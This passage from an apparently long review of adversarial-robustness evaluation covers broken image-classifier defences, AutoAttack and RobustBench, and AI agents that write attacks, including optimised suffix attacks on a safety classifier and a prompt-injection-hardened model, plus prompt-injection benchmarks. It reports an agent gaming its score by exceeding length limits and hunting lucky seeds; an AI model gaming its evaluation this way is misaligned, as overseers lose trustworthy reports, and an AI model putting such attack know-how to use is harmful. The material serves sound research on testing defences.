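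Other defences took more thought to break. A detector called "The Odds are Odd" adds noise to each picture and checks how much the logits shift. Its designers expected altered pictures to shift by an unusual amount, and pictures from standard attacks do shift either too much or too little. Tramèr and colleagues instead altered each input until its logits matched those of an ordinary picture of something else. The altered input then reacted to noise much as an ordinary picture does. Accuracy fell to 17%, and then to 0% when they also averaged over the random noise.

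A similar detector, "Turning a Weakness into a Strength", accepts a picture only if random noise does not change its label and a further attack can change the label with a small alteration. The designers assumed that no adversarial input could pass both tests. Their own attack combined four loss terms, two of which had no usable gradient. Tramèr and colleagues first made an adversarial input that the classifier mislabelled with high confidence, then searched along the line between that input and the original picture for a point that passed both tests. Their attack reduced accuracy to below 1%.

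The original evaluation of the asymmetrical detector used an attack that unnecessarily tried to fool the detectors for all labels at once, although the defence uses only the one for the predicted label. The stronger attack targeted one wrong label at a time, tried to fool both the classifier and that label's detector, and kept the best result. Another defence, built from generative models, computed each label's score from four terms, but only one had much influence. An attack on that term, combined with the logit-matching idea to get past the detector, reduced accuracy to 1%.

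These attacks required no new techniques. Tramèr and colleagues found that their attacks were consistently simpler than the designers' own, and they say the designers missed them because of how they tested. Designers often reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Three of the thirteen papers had no adaptive evaluation.

Some of the thirteen defenses kept part of their robustness. Mixup inference ended at 43.9% accuracy under attack, close to the 42.5% of the adversarially trained network it was built on, so it added little. ME-Net, which deletes random pixels and reconstructs the picture, kept 15%. Removing the reconstruction step did not make the attack more successful, which suggests that the network itself had learned some robustness. Tramèr and colleagues say that the ideas behind the defenses may have merit, but that the designers had not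 shown it.

Adversarial training did not fix the weak designs. The k-Winners-Take-All network trained this way was far less robust than an ordinary adversarially trained network, and ME-Net with adversarial training was less robust than adversarial training alone. The attack used in training was probably too weak, as with thermometer encoding.

### Diffusion purification

Diffusion purification is a more recent defence that uses a diffusion model, an image generator that works by removing noise step by step. It adds noise to each incoming picture and then uses the model to remove it, which is meant to remove the attacker's changes too. The process is hard to attack properly because it is long and random.

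Talluri reports that Kassis and colleagues found in 2025 that the purification defense's robustness collapses once the attacker computes the gradients correctly and the tester runs the randomized defense enough times. This held even when the defense took a majority vote over several purified copies. Xiao and colleagues independently reached the same conclusion with a test system called DiffHammer.

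The results were less severe in the 2026 re-test by Du and colleagues, described earlier, where one such defence kept 42.75% accuracy even under exact gradients. That figure depends partly on how they treated the randomness, and it is only an upper bound.

### Two frozen models under public attack

Most re-tests give two numbers, one from the designers and one from the attackers. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues set up something closer to a continuous record in *MNIST challenge* (2017). They trained one digit classifier adversarially, froze it, and invited anyone to attack it. Each entry contained altered versions of all 10,000 test images, with every pixel within 0.3 of its original value on a scale from 0 to 1.

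At first the team published the training code but kept the trained network secret. They also published a digital fingerprint of the model file so that any later change to it could be detected. Entrants had to attack other networks, such as copies they had trained themselves, and hope that the resulting pictures would also fool the secret one. The best entry reduced its accuracy to 92.76%. In October 2017 the team released the network, and a leaderboard for white-box attacks followed.

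| Date | Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 6 November 2017 | One step along the gradient | 96.36% |
| 6 November 2017 | PGD, 100 steps | 92.52% |
| 6 November 2017 | PGD, 100 steps, 50 random restarts | 89.62% |
| 23 May 2018 | Logit difference, with the best target label | 88.85% |
| 28 February 2019 | Interval attacks | 88.42% |
| 14 January 2020 | Square Attack | 88.25% |
| 28 October 2020 | PCROS Attack | 88.04% |
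| 30 August 2021 | Guided Local Attack | 88.00% |

The first three rows come from the same day, and the score differs by almost 7 points between them. Nearly four years of new attacks then took off only another 1.62 points, or 162 pictures. The team stopped accepting entries in May 2022. (An entry at 88.06% carries the date 29 February 2019, which did not exist. It was probably 2020, which would also put it in the right place in the sequence.)

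The parallel CIFAR-10 challenge of Mądry and colleagues used a limit of 8 levels. When the white-box leaderboard opened in December 2017, the frozen network scored 47.04% under 20-step PGD. By August 2018, ten random restarts had lowered this to 45.21%, and a different attack to 44.71%. RobustBench now lists the network at 44.04%, so the published figure was at least 3 points too high. The figure for k-Winners-Take-All was nearly 50 points too high.

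Scores for newer adversarially trained models have fallen even less. RobustBench gives two scores for each model, one from its standard suite of attacks and one for the best-known robust accuracy. For eleven adversarially trained models, the lower score comes from the designers' own evaluation, which added an attack called MultiTargeted that tries one wrong label after another. That evaluation lowered the scores by 0.01 to 0.13 percentage points, or 1 to 13 of the 10,000 test pictures.

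### Why some results held

Most of the results that held up come from ordinary networks made robust by adversarial training. Gradient attacks work well on such networks because nothing in them blocks or distorts the gradient. Most of the overturned defences had an extra component, such as a clean-up step, a detector, a vote or an unusual activation function, that the designers' attack had not handled properly.

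RobustBench allows a more direct comparison because some of its entries add a component to a model that is also on the list. For example, MeanSparse adds an operation to an already trained network, and another defence adds a block that solves a differential equation.

| Addition | Original model, best-known | With the addition, standard suite | With the addition, best-known |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, on the top-ranked model | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
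| MeanSparse, on a smaller model | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Differential-equation block | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

Under the standard suite, all three additions seem to help, in one case by almost 5 points. Under stronger attacks, those gains disappear, and each model scores lower than the one it was built from. For MeanSparse, the stronger attack used BPDA, which replaces a step that blocks gradients with a smooth stand-in. For the differential-equation block, attackers made images that fooled the original model and used them on the modified one. These comparisons don't prove that the additions made the models less robust, because the original models' scores are also only upper bounds.

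The effort put into the first evaluation also matters. The MNIST challenge opened with 50 restarts of a 100-step attack. Had its organisers published only the one-step result, the record would show a claim of 96% that later fell to 88% for the same network. The diverse ensemble's designers made roughly this mistake, and their model's score fell much further.

Some of the stability may come from a lack of independent attackers. The designers of the eleven models chose the extra attack themselves, and MultiTargeted is a gradient attack much like those in the standard suite. The two frozen models are better evidence, because outsiders had a public reason to lower the score.

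### When attacks agree

Similar scores from several attacks are weak evidence that few failures remain. On the first day of the MNIST record, PGD with 50 restarts gave 89.62% with one loss and 89.71% with another. These scores differed by only 0.09 points, but later attacks lowered the bound by 1.62 points.

The diverse ensemble is a worse case. Its designers ran several attacks and got broadly similar results, but all the attacks followed the gradient in much the same way and stopped after 10 steps. Because the attacks shared this fault, their agreement was no evidence about the failures they had missed.

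Agreement between attacks is stronger evidence when they search differently. Square Attack, which uses random search instead of gradients, lowered the MNIST network's accuracy to 88.25%, within a tenth of a point of the best gradient attacks of the time. Gradient masking would not have stopped it, so the network's score probably does not depend on masking. Uesato and colleagues made a similar comparison on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network but still called the evidence far from conclusive.

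Attacks with similar scores may also break different pictures. The MNIST leaderboard ranks each entry separately. If the attacks at 88.00% and 88.04% missed different pictures, counting a picture as broken when either attack succeeds would lower the bound again.

The overlap between two attacks can give a rough estimate of how many breakable pictures both missed. Biologists use the same method to estimate an animal population from two rounds of trapping. In the earlier worked example, attack A broke 300 pictures, attack B broke 250, and both broke 150. B therefore broke half of the pictures that A broke. If B also broke half of all breakable pictures, there are 500 in total, 100 more than the two attacks broke together. True robust accuracy would be about 40% instead of 50%.

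The estimate of missed failures assumes that the attacks succeed independently, which they rarely do. A picture whose adversarial inputs are hard for one attack to find is usually hard for the other, so their successes overlap more than they would by chance and the estimate is too low. Two attacks that miss the same failures could succeed on exactly the same pictures, which would make the estimate zero. Agreement between attacks can make a bound more plausible, but showing that it is tight requires a proof.

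### The same pattern in privacy defences

Model inversion is a privacy attack that tries to reconstruct recognisable faces from the training data of a classifier that identifies people from photographs. Testers measure leakage as the share of reconstructions that a separate classifier recognises as the right person, so a weak attack makes a model look private. Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, changed only the loss and the step size of the standard attack. On one set of faces, measured leakage rose by a factor of between 1.16 and 6.59 for nearly every model. It rose from 10.5% to 69.2% for a defence called NegLS, and from 40.1% to 87.3% for another called Trap-MID. Leakage from an undefended model rose from 82.3% to 96.9%, so Trap-MID's advantage over it shrank from 42 points to under 10. The scoring is also uncertain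 in a way that image classification is not. For one adversarially trained model, the share of recognisable faces was 43.0% or 90.1% for the same reconstructions, depending on which classifier scored them.

### Attacks written by AI agents

All the re-tests of image defences above took expert work. Carlini, Rando and colleagues built *AutoAdvExBench* to measure whether AI agents, language models that can write and run code, can do that work instead. They searched more than 600,000 papers and found 211 varied defences with public code. They could run the code for only 46 of the papers, which gave 51 implementations. They added 24 defences from a self-study course, where the code is short and easy to read.

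The agent receives the defence's code, 1,000 pictures and a limit on how much it may change each one, and has to return altered pictures. It succeeds if the model's accuracy on them falls below half its accuracy on unaltered pictures. General-purpose coding agents did not break any defences, so Carlini, Rando and colleagues built an agent that works in four stages: run the defence, make it differentiable, try a one-step attack, and extend that attack to many steps. A later version of the paper, by Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), added stronger models.

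| Attacker | Real research code (51) | Course exercises (24) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13% | 75% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 30% | 79% |
| Strongest combination of agents | 37% | 87% |

Of the 51 real defences, the agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 running in the required form and made 22 differentiable. The one-step attack worked on 13 and the full attack on 11. When a defence's gradient gave the attack no useful direction, the agent never found the right fix. Old software was also an obstacle. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for the first version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library.

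A perfect score may not be possible, because the collection includes a few adversarially trained models, and some models of this kind may be too robust to count as broken under any attack. For example, Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model has a clean accuracy of 87.14% on RobustBench. An attacker would have to get it below 43.57%, half its clean accuracy, but the lowest accuracy any known attack has reached is 44.04%. The benchmark's scores also come from models released in 2024 and 2025, so they are weak evidence of what newer agents can do.

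*Claudini* (2026) instead gives agents the task of inventing better attack algorithms for language models. These attacks add a short string of tokens to a prompt and use the model's gradients to adjust the string until the model gives the answer the attacker wants. The agents write the programs that search for these strings. Each agent, Claude Opus 4.6 in most experiments, starts with 33 published methods and their results. It writes a new variant, runs it with a fixed amount of compute, checks the score and tries again, about 100 times.

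One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. On 40 harmful requests that the agents had not seen, the best published method succeeded 47.5% of the time, while the best algorithms from two separate runs succeeded 75% and 80% of the time. With so few requests, each figure has a margin of error of around 15 points, but the improvement is too large to be due to chance alone.

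In the second, more surprising result, algorithms that the agents had developed on three unrelated models also worked against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection. The agents had developed them with random strings of tokens as the desired output. The best ones succeeded on all 50 test instructions, while the best published method reached 82% even after automatic tuning. The defended model had not changed, but the upper bound on its robustness in this test fell from 18% to zero.

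The agents had few new ideas. They made most of their progress by combining parts of published methods and tuning their settings, and they did much worse without the library of methods. This suggests that the published attacks could have been much stronger, and that scores measured with them overstated the defences' robustness.

Agents can also cheat. Late in one run, Claude began using strings longer than the rules allowed and searching for lucky random seeds, which improved the score on the training example but not on new ones. In a robustness test, a string over the length limit would be an invalid success, so someone other than the agent has to check the limits.

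*Claudini* argues that attacks of this kind should become the minimum test for any new defence. In 2020, by contrast, Tramèr and colleagues wrote that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" and that people must design them by hand. They were thinking of fixed tools, which run the same way on every model, whereas an agent can read a defence's code and write a new attack for it. *AutoAdvExBench* shows that agents could already do this for some real defences in 2025.

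The two positions conflict less if the agents' attacks serve only as a minimum test. A defence that fails against them has a lower score, regardless of who wrote the attack. One that survives may still fail against an attack by a person who understands it better. Tramèr and colleagues also warn that for any given attack, someone can build a defence that blocks it without being robust. Designers who tune a defence until a particular agent's attacks fail could unintentionally build such a defence.

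### What cheap attacks do to a reported score

Until recently, a defence could keep its published score simply because nobody had attacked it. Carlini, Rando and colleagues note that researchers rarely consider breaking a single defence worth publishing, so attack papers tend to cover eight, ten or thirteen defences at a time. The agents in their first round of tests cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence. At that price, anyone can attack a new defence on the day its code appears and try again whenever a better model comes out.

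Weakly tested scores would then fall much sooner. Designers can also run the same agents before they publish, which would lower the first score and leave less for later attackers to find. The difference could be large, since the attacks available on the first day accounted for most of the total decline in the MNIST record.

If attacks took little effort, an unbroken score would also be more informative. A defence's score deserves more confidence when many capable agents have tried and failed to break it than when no one has tried, provided that someone records the failures. Attack papers seldom do. Tramèr and colleagues complain that earlier ones usually showed only the final, successful attack and left out the attempts that had failed.

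Attackers cannot test many older scores until someone rebuilds the defences. Of the 211 defences with public code that Carlini, Rando and colleagues selected, more than three-quarters did not run after a few hours of work, mostly because of outdated libraries and missing instructions.

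## How standard attack suites work and why they age

An attack suite is a fixed collection of attacks that testers run the same way on every model. The most widely used suite for image classifiers is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein published in 2020. They argued that designers had tested their defences so unreliably that it was hard to tell good ideas from bad ones. RobustBench now uses AutoAttack for its standard scores.

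### The four attacks in AutoAttack

Two of the attacks are versions of Auto-PGD (APGD), a form of projected gradient descent that adjusts its own step size so that it searches widely at first and then refines the best picture it has found. APGD starts with steps of twice the perturbation limit, or 16 levels when the limit is 8, and projects the picture back inside the limit after each step. In a run of 100 steps, it checks progress at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving and the step size did not change at the last check. Each time it halves the step size, it returns to the best version of the picture found so far.

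The first version of APGD uses cross-entropy, which can round to zero on very confident models. The second uses a targeted form of the scaled logit difference described earlier, called the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

$$L_t = -\frac{z_y - z_t}{z_{(1)} - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(z_{(3)} + z_{(4)}\right)}.$$

Here *z*_y is the logit of the correct label, and *z*_t is the logit of the wrong label the attack targets. The denominator uses the highest, third-highest and fourth-highest logits.

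APGD runs once for each of the nine wrong labels that score highest on the original picture, aiming for that label each time. This covers every wrong label on CIFAR-10 but only 9 of 999 on ImageNet. Croce and Hein compared this with an attack that accepts any wrong label and starts from five random points. Aiming at one label at a time gave a lower robust accuracy in 35 of 36 tests on colour images, by up to 12.5 points.

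The third attack, Fast Adaptive Boundary (FAB), looks for the smallest change to a picture that makes the model mislabel it. At each step it treats the boundary between the correct label and a chosen wrong label as flat, and moves towards the nearest point on it. It also tries nine wrong labels. If the smallest change it finds is within the allowed limit, the attack counts as successful on that picture.

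The fourth attack, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It changes randomly chosen square patches and keeps a change only if it moves the model's scores closer to a misclassification, for up to 5,000 queries. It is usually weaker than the gradient attacks, but gradient masking does not stop it.

AutoAttack runs its four attacks in sequence and passes on only the pictures that the model still labels correctly. If 900 pictures enter the first attack and it succeeds on 350, the second attack receives the other 550. This combines the attacks picture by picture, as attack bundling does, but takes less computation. Scionis and colleagues found that, under ℓ∞ limits, AutoAttack used between 192 queries per picture on the most fragile of 13 models and 6,691 on the most robust.

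Croce and Hein call the suite "parameter-free" because the attacks' settings, such as 100 steps for each gradient run, are the same for every model. The tester supplies only the model, the pictures and the limit. A designer can no longer accidentally weaken the test by choosing a poor step size or stopping after 10 steps.

### What the first large test found

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models, most of them from recent conference papers. For 48 of them, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the designers had reported. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 points for 8. The designers of the remaining model had used 180 restarts of a 200-step attack, and AutoAttack's score was 0.03 points higher than theirs. Some designers had used only part of the test set, so small differences mean little.

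The table gives the robust accuracy that each attack left when it ran alone.

| Model | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted | FAB | Square Attack | All four | Designers' figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues), CIFAR-10 | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% | 47.04% |
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues), MNIST | 90.57% | 90.57% | 93.69% | 88.56% | 88.50% | 89.62% |
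| Network trained with an alternative to cross-entropy, CIFAR-10 | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% | 31.4% |
| k-Winners-Take-All, CIFAR-10 | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% | 52.4% |

Three of the attacks failed badly on at least one model. Cross-entropy APGD barely affected the network in the third row, although targeted APGD succeeded against it on every image. FAB left the accuracy of k-Winners-Take-All at its clean value of 79.28%. Targeted APGD was the most reliable, coming within 12 points of the best attack on every model.

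Croce and Hein also tested randomised defences, averaging 20 gradients at each APGD step. AutoAttack gave a lower robustness score than the defences' designers had reported in all nine tests, and the gap was more than 10 points in seven of them.

One MNIST network, trained to be certifiable, has a proven robust accuracy of at least 93.32%. AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 93.96%, so no future attack can lower that score by more than 0.64 points.

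### RobustBench's rules

Croce and colleagues built RobustBench around AutoAttack and restricted it to models that the suite can test reliably. They exclude three kinds of classifier:

- Models whose gradients are zero almost everywhere, for example because they round their inputs. Gradient attacks fail on them, and the usual remedy, BPDA, needs a new stand-in function for each defence.
- Models that make random choices, which change the meaning of robust accuracy and make standard attacks much less effective.
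- Models that solve an optimisation problem each time they classify a picture, as Defense-GAN does. Computing gradients through that process is very difficult or extremely expensive.

Croce and colleagues say that uncertified defences of these kinds often obstruct attacks without making the model much more robust. They prefer a restricted leaderboard with reliable scores to an open one that might greatly overstate robustness. They concede that the rules could discourage research on the excluded designs, and plan to relax them if reliable standard tests appear. Designers must also publish a paper and share the trained model, publicly or privately, so that the organisers can run AutoAttack on it themselves.

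### The warning flag and the two scores

RobustBench ranks models by best-known robust accuracy, which is the lowest score from AutoAttack or any other reported attack, and shows the AutoAttack score in a separate column. On the CIFAR-10 list at 8/255, the two scores are identical for 83 of the 99 entries. This may mean that AutoAttack found nearly all the adversarial examples for those models, or only that nobody has reported a stronger attack on them.

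Another column marks AutoAttack's result as possibly unreliable when Square Attack lowers robust accuracy more than 0.2 points below the level the three gradient attacks reached. A gradient-free attack that does better than gradient attacks is a sign of gradient masking.

Croce and colleagues added the warning because of k-Winners-Take-All. A tiny change to the picture can alter which values each layer keeps, so the output jumps and the gradient at one point poorly predicts how the output changes nearby. k-Winners-Take-All still follows all three rules, because its gradients are not zero, it uses no randomness and it solves no optimisation problem.

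AutoAttack reduced the model's robust accuracy from the reported 52.4% to 18.50%, and Square Attack, one of the attacks in the suite, accounted for more than 10 points of the drop. AutoAttack's fixed settings run Square Attack from only one random starting point. When Croce and colleagues used 30, the score fell to 7.40%. (The 0.16% given earlier for this defence is for a different network.)

The warning misses failures that Square Attack cannot expose. It is off for both MeanSparse models, even though attacks using BPDA lowered their scores. Many older entries have "unknown" in the warning column.

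### Better attacks

A valid AutoAttack score remains an upper bound on the model's robust accuracy however old it is. It becomes outdated when better attacks give tighter bounds, or when the models people want to compare change.

AutoAttack's design dates from 2020. Croce and colleagues said they would adopt a new suite if one consistently did better with a similar amount of computation, but *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), posted in September, still describes AutoAttack as the leaderboard's standard tool. To estimate how far such a suite has fallen behind, researchers compare its results with the best results from a large pool of attacks.

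*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) ran 102 implementations of 20 gradient attacks on nine models. Each implementation could use up to 2,000 queries per picture, where each forward or backward pass through the model counted as one query. The paper pooled the results for each picture to get the attack frontier described earlier.

Both groups score an attack by how close it comes to the frontier across all perturbation sizes. Let ρ_a(ε) be the robust accuracy that attack *a* leaves at limit ε. The curve starts at the clean accuracy ρ(0) and falls as the limit grows. If ε₀ is the limit at which the frontier reaches zero, the area under the attack's curve is

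$$A_a = \int_0^{\varepsilon_0} \rho_a(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon,$$

and the attack optimality index is

$$\text{AOI}(a) = \frac{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_0 - A_a}{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_0 - A_*},$$

where *A*_* is the area under the frontier's curve. The product ρ(0)ε₀ is the area that would remain if no attack ever succeeded. The index therefore divides the area that one attack removes by the area that the whole pool removes.

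Suppose a model has 90% clean accuracy and the frontier reaches zero at 20 levels. The full area is 0.9 × 20 = 18. If the area under the frontier is 6 and the area under the attack's curve is 6.6, the index is (18 − 6.6)/(18 − 6), or 95%.

No attack in AttackBench averaged 100%. Under ℓ∞ limits on CIFAR-10, targeted APGD came closest, at 97.6%. Scores also varied widely between implementations of the same attack. Under an ℓ1 limit, which restricts the sum of all the changes to a picture, the original APGD code scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 and another library's version about 26%. That version started from five random points by default instead of one, and used up its queries before trying smaller changes. On ImageNet under ℓ∞ limits, the original code scored only 39.1%, compared with 97% for a third version that used the DLR loss instead of cross-entropy. Two testers who both report "APGD" may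 therefore have run attacks of very different strength.

### AutoAttack against the frontier

Scionis and colleagues used the same idea to build new suites. Their pool contains seven methods that search for the smallest harmful change, with extra runs from random starting points and others aimed at particular wrong labels. A program starts with no attacks, repeatedly assigns queries wherever they raise the average index most per query, and stops at 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries per picture. They built the suites on 17 models and tested them on 13 others, using 1,000 pictures for each.

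AutoAttack tests one perturbation size at a time, so it was run at about ten sizes on each model and the points were joined with straight lines. This may slightly understate AutoAttack's index, because a straight line between two points lies above the true curve wherever the curve is convex. The table compares AutoAttack with the 12,000-query suites on the 13 held-out models.

| Limit | AutoAttack, mean index | New suite, mean index | Models where the new suite's index was equal or higher | Models where its robust accuracy at the standard size was equal or lower | Mean change in robust accuracy at the standard size |
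|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 97.8% | 98.9% | 13 | 10 | 0.6 points lower |
| ℓ2 | 97.1% | 99.6% | 12 | 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| ℓ∞ | 99.2% | 99.6% | 10 | 5 | 0.2 points higher |

AutoAttack has aged very little on the task people use it for most. At the standard ℓ∞ perturbation sizes, it still gave slightly lower robustness scores than the new suite on average, using at most 6,691 queries per image. The new suite was not built for those sizes, which gave AutoAttack an advantage in this comparison.

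The gaps are larger under ℓ2 limits, especially on ImageNet. One ImageNet model's robust accuracy fell from 20.3% under AutoAttack to 15.5% under the new suite. All the ImageNet models in the study had been trained against ℓ∞ attacks, so the ℓ2 test also differed from their training conditions.

### The frontier is only a bound

Like any attack result, the frontier's curve is an upper bound on true robust accuracy. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) calls this pooled curve the "best-known lower bound on robustness", which reverses the direction of the bound.

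An index of 100% means only that an attack did as well as the pool, and every attack in the pool may miss the same adversarial inputs. Adding a stronger attack to the pool would then lower all their indexes, even though the attacks had not changed. An attack from outside the pool could exceed 100% by finding smaller changes than those on the frontier. AutoAttack could do this because one of its components, Square Attack, is not in Scionis and colleagues' pool.

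Both pools contain only gradient attacks, so Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot properly evaluate defences that mask gradients or contain steps with no usable gradient. For example, AutoAttack's most effective method against k-Winners-Take-All was Square Attack, which neither pool includes.

### Defences tuned to the suite

When everyone uses the same suite, designers can unintentionally choose defences that score well because of its weaknesses. Suppose a designer trains ten versions of a defence, all with a true robust accuracy of 50%. Depending on the version, AutoAttack fails to find any of the existing adversarial inputs for 0% to 4% of the pictures, so the scores range from 50% to 54%. A designer who publishes the highest-scoring version picks the one that AutoAttack tests least well. The 54% is still a valid upper bound, but it makes the defence look better than an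 equally robust rival that AutoAttack measures exactly. Trying more versions strengthens this selection effect.

A designer could also do this deliberately, by adding a component that stops the four known attacks. Readers cannot tell either case from a real improvement by the published score alone. Croce and colleagues invite outside attacks on RobustBench models partly to guard against such over-adaptation. Static prompt sets, the fixed lists of attack prompts that testers reuse on language models, have the same weakness.

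Attacks can also be tuned too closely to familiar defences. Croce and colleagues note that researchers often test new attacks on the same two public models. On one of these, Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, the best two attacks differed by only 0.03 points, so the result is little help in predicting how they would compare on other models. Croce and colleagues therefore recommend testing new attacks on many of the trained models available through RobustBench.

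### Defences that break the suite's assumptions

AutoAttack assumes that a model fails as soon as any other label scores higher than the correct one. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) studies a defence for which this is false. The defence gives every real label a "dummy" partner, so a CIFAR-10 classifier produces 20 scores instead of 10. During training, the network learns to label ordinary cat pictures "cat" and adversarially altered ones "dummy cat". In use, the classifier converts "dummy cat" back to "cat".

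Suppose the scores for a cat picture are 5 for "cat", 3 for "dummy cat" and 2 for "dog". An ordinary attack might change them to 1, 6 and 2. "Cat" no longer has the highest score, so the attack has reached its goal, but the classifier converts "dummy cat" to "cat" and gives the right answer. To fool it, an attacker must raise the score of some unrelated label above both partners. With *K* real labels, and the dummy for label *y* in position *y* + *K*, the condition for success is

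$$\max(z_y,\ z_{y+K}) \;<\; \max_{i \notin \{y,\,y+K\}} z_i.$$

DAWA pushes down both partners at once. Its loss is a weighted sum of two cross-entropy terms, one for the real label and one for its dummy:

$$L = \alpha\,L_{\text{CE}}(y) + (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{CE}}(y+K), \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-c\,(z_y - z_{y+K})}}.$$

The partner with the higher score gets more weight, and *c* controls how sharply the weight shifts. Yu and colleagues found that a gradual shift worked better than attacking only the higher-scoring partner at each step.

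They tested three versions of the defence on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, each using a different form of adversarial training. Under AutoAttack, the best version had a robust accuracy of 58.61%. DAWA reduced this to 32.01% in 100 steps, and to 29.52% with 1,000 steps that included runs aimed at particular labels. The other two versions' scores fell from 57.18% to 31.32% and from 50.18% to 39.83%. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the three scores fell by 10 to 15 points.

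The leading version had seemed to combine high robustness with a clean accuracy of 88.81%. Its new score is well below the 44.04% of Mądry and colleagues' 2017 network, although that network is larger.

DAWA overtook AutoAttack's final result within three steps, so the adversarial inputs were not hard to find. AutoAttack was searching for the wrong kind of failure, and running it longer with the same objective would be an inefficient fix. None of RobustBench's three exclusions covers dummy classes. Compared with a pool of attacks that all shared its objective, AutoAttack could have looked close to the frontier while its score was 29 points too high.

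### When the perturbation size stops being informative

A fixed perturbation size is useful for comparing models only if they do not all score near zero or near their clean accuracy. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a comparison of image classifiers on many qualities besides accuracy, used simpler one-step and many-step gradient attacks as its main test instead of AutoAttack, because almost every model without adversarial training scored below 0.1 (10%) under AutoAttack. The simpler attacks left more variation between models, but some of that variation may come from how well each model resists weak attacks. Running AutoAttack with a smaller perturbation size could also separate the models while keeping the bounds tighter.

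Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2021), in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, object that the 8/255 limit on changes to a picture is unrealistically large. They built a simple detector that looks for unusual frequency patterns in a picture. On an undefended CIFAR-10 network, AutoAttack fooled the classifier on every picture, but the detector caught all the altered pictures in the test sample. It missed 53% of those made by DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest change that fools the classifier. Detection also tended to become easier as image resolution increased. Lorenz and colleagues conclude that a test this strong could hold back defences that would be useful in practice.

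Their experiment does not show that a detector would stop a determined attacker. None of the attacks was designed to avoid the detector, and many earlier detectors failed once attackers took them into account. AutoAttack is also not designed to make its changes inconspicuous, since any change within the limit counts as equally good. The experiment is better evidence that 8/255 is a poor model of an attacker who has to escape notice. It does not affect the validity of AutoAttack's scores for classifiers without a detector.

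Testing at a single perturbation size also doesn't show how quickly a model's accuracy falls as the size limit increases, and two models can rank differently at another size. Scionis and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the whole curve of accuracy against perturbation size.

### The case for a standard suite and the case for adaptive attacks

Supporters of standard suites point out that designers have tested their own defences badly. Croce and Hein found that even papers that tried to follow published guidelines could produce poor evaluations. AutoAttack would have given a better estimate for nearly all of the 49 models they tested, with no tuning and no knowledge of the defence. It also runs the same attacks on every model, whereas the strength of an adaptive attack depends on the skill and patience of the person who designs it. If an expert spends a week attacking one defence and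 an afternoon attacking another, the first may look less robust only because of the extra effort.

Relying on volunteers to design attacks has also worked poorly. RobustML, an earlier website, collected claims from designers of defenses and depended entirely on outsiders to test them. Croce and colleagues say too few people submitted evaluations for the site to give a full picture of recent work.

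Supporters of adaptive attacks reply that a real attacker can study the defence and will not stop at four standard methods. Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences by working out what each one depended on. The dummy-class results also show how much a fixed test can miss when its definition of failure doesn't fit the defence. RobustBench avoids part of this problem by excluding defences that its standard suite evaluates poorly, but those defences still need testing.

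Croce and Hein accept much of this, describing AutoAttack as a "minimal test" for new defences. The best-known column on RobustBench shows an adaptive attack's result in place of the suite's score whenever the adaptive result is lower. Standard and adaptive attacks both give valid upper bounds, so testers can run both and keep the lower result for each picture.

The remaining disagreement is about how much a high AutoAttack score shows when no other attack has been tried. For an ordinary adversarially trained network under an ℓ∞ limit, evidence from the larger attack pools suggests that the score is usually close to the lowest that known attacks can reach. The score is much weaker evidence for a defence with a new component. Its designers know best which of AutoAttack's assumptions might be wrong, but they also have the least incentive to find an attack that exploits the error. Cheap attacks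 by AI agents could partly make up for this, but their strength would vary with the agent and its budget, so a leaderboard would still need a fixed suite so that all models share at least one test.

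## Attack tests of language models

Attacking a language model also means searching for inputs that make it fail, but the permitted inputs, the search method and the scoring differ from those used in attacks on image models.

### From pixels to text

Image attacks may change each picture only within a small limit, so testers can compare models under the same rules. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, point out that researchers almost always let someone attacking a language model submit any text. Some attacks then succeed trivially, since an attacker could supply a harmful passage and ask the model to repeat it, which produces forbidden text without revealing a new weakness. Researchers have no agreed rule for excluding such cases.

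Prompt injection tests are better defined because the system around the model sets some of the limits. For example, a tester may let the attacker write the body of one email and count a success if the agent then sends a message to a particular address, which a program can check. AgentDojo, a widely used test, simulates an office workspace, travel booking, a bank and the messaging service Slack. Each scenario pairs an ordinary task from the user with a harmful one that the attacker tries to make the agent carry out.

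Finding a successful attack is harder with text than with images. The gradient predicts the effect of raising a pixel value by one level. An attacker can't change a token gradually, only swap it for another, and the gradient describes points between tokens that correspond to no text. According to Nasr and colleagues, one well-known gradient attack takes 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512 queries each) to optimise a string of 20 tokens. They consider gradient attacks on language models unreliable and generally recommend working on the text directly. In most attacks that do so, a second language model proposes a prompt, sees how the target responds and rewrites it. People can also do this by hand.

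Deciding whether a jailbreak has succeeded is also harder than comparing two labels, and testers usually leave that judgement to yet another language model.

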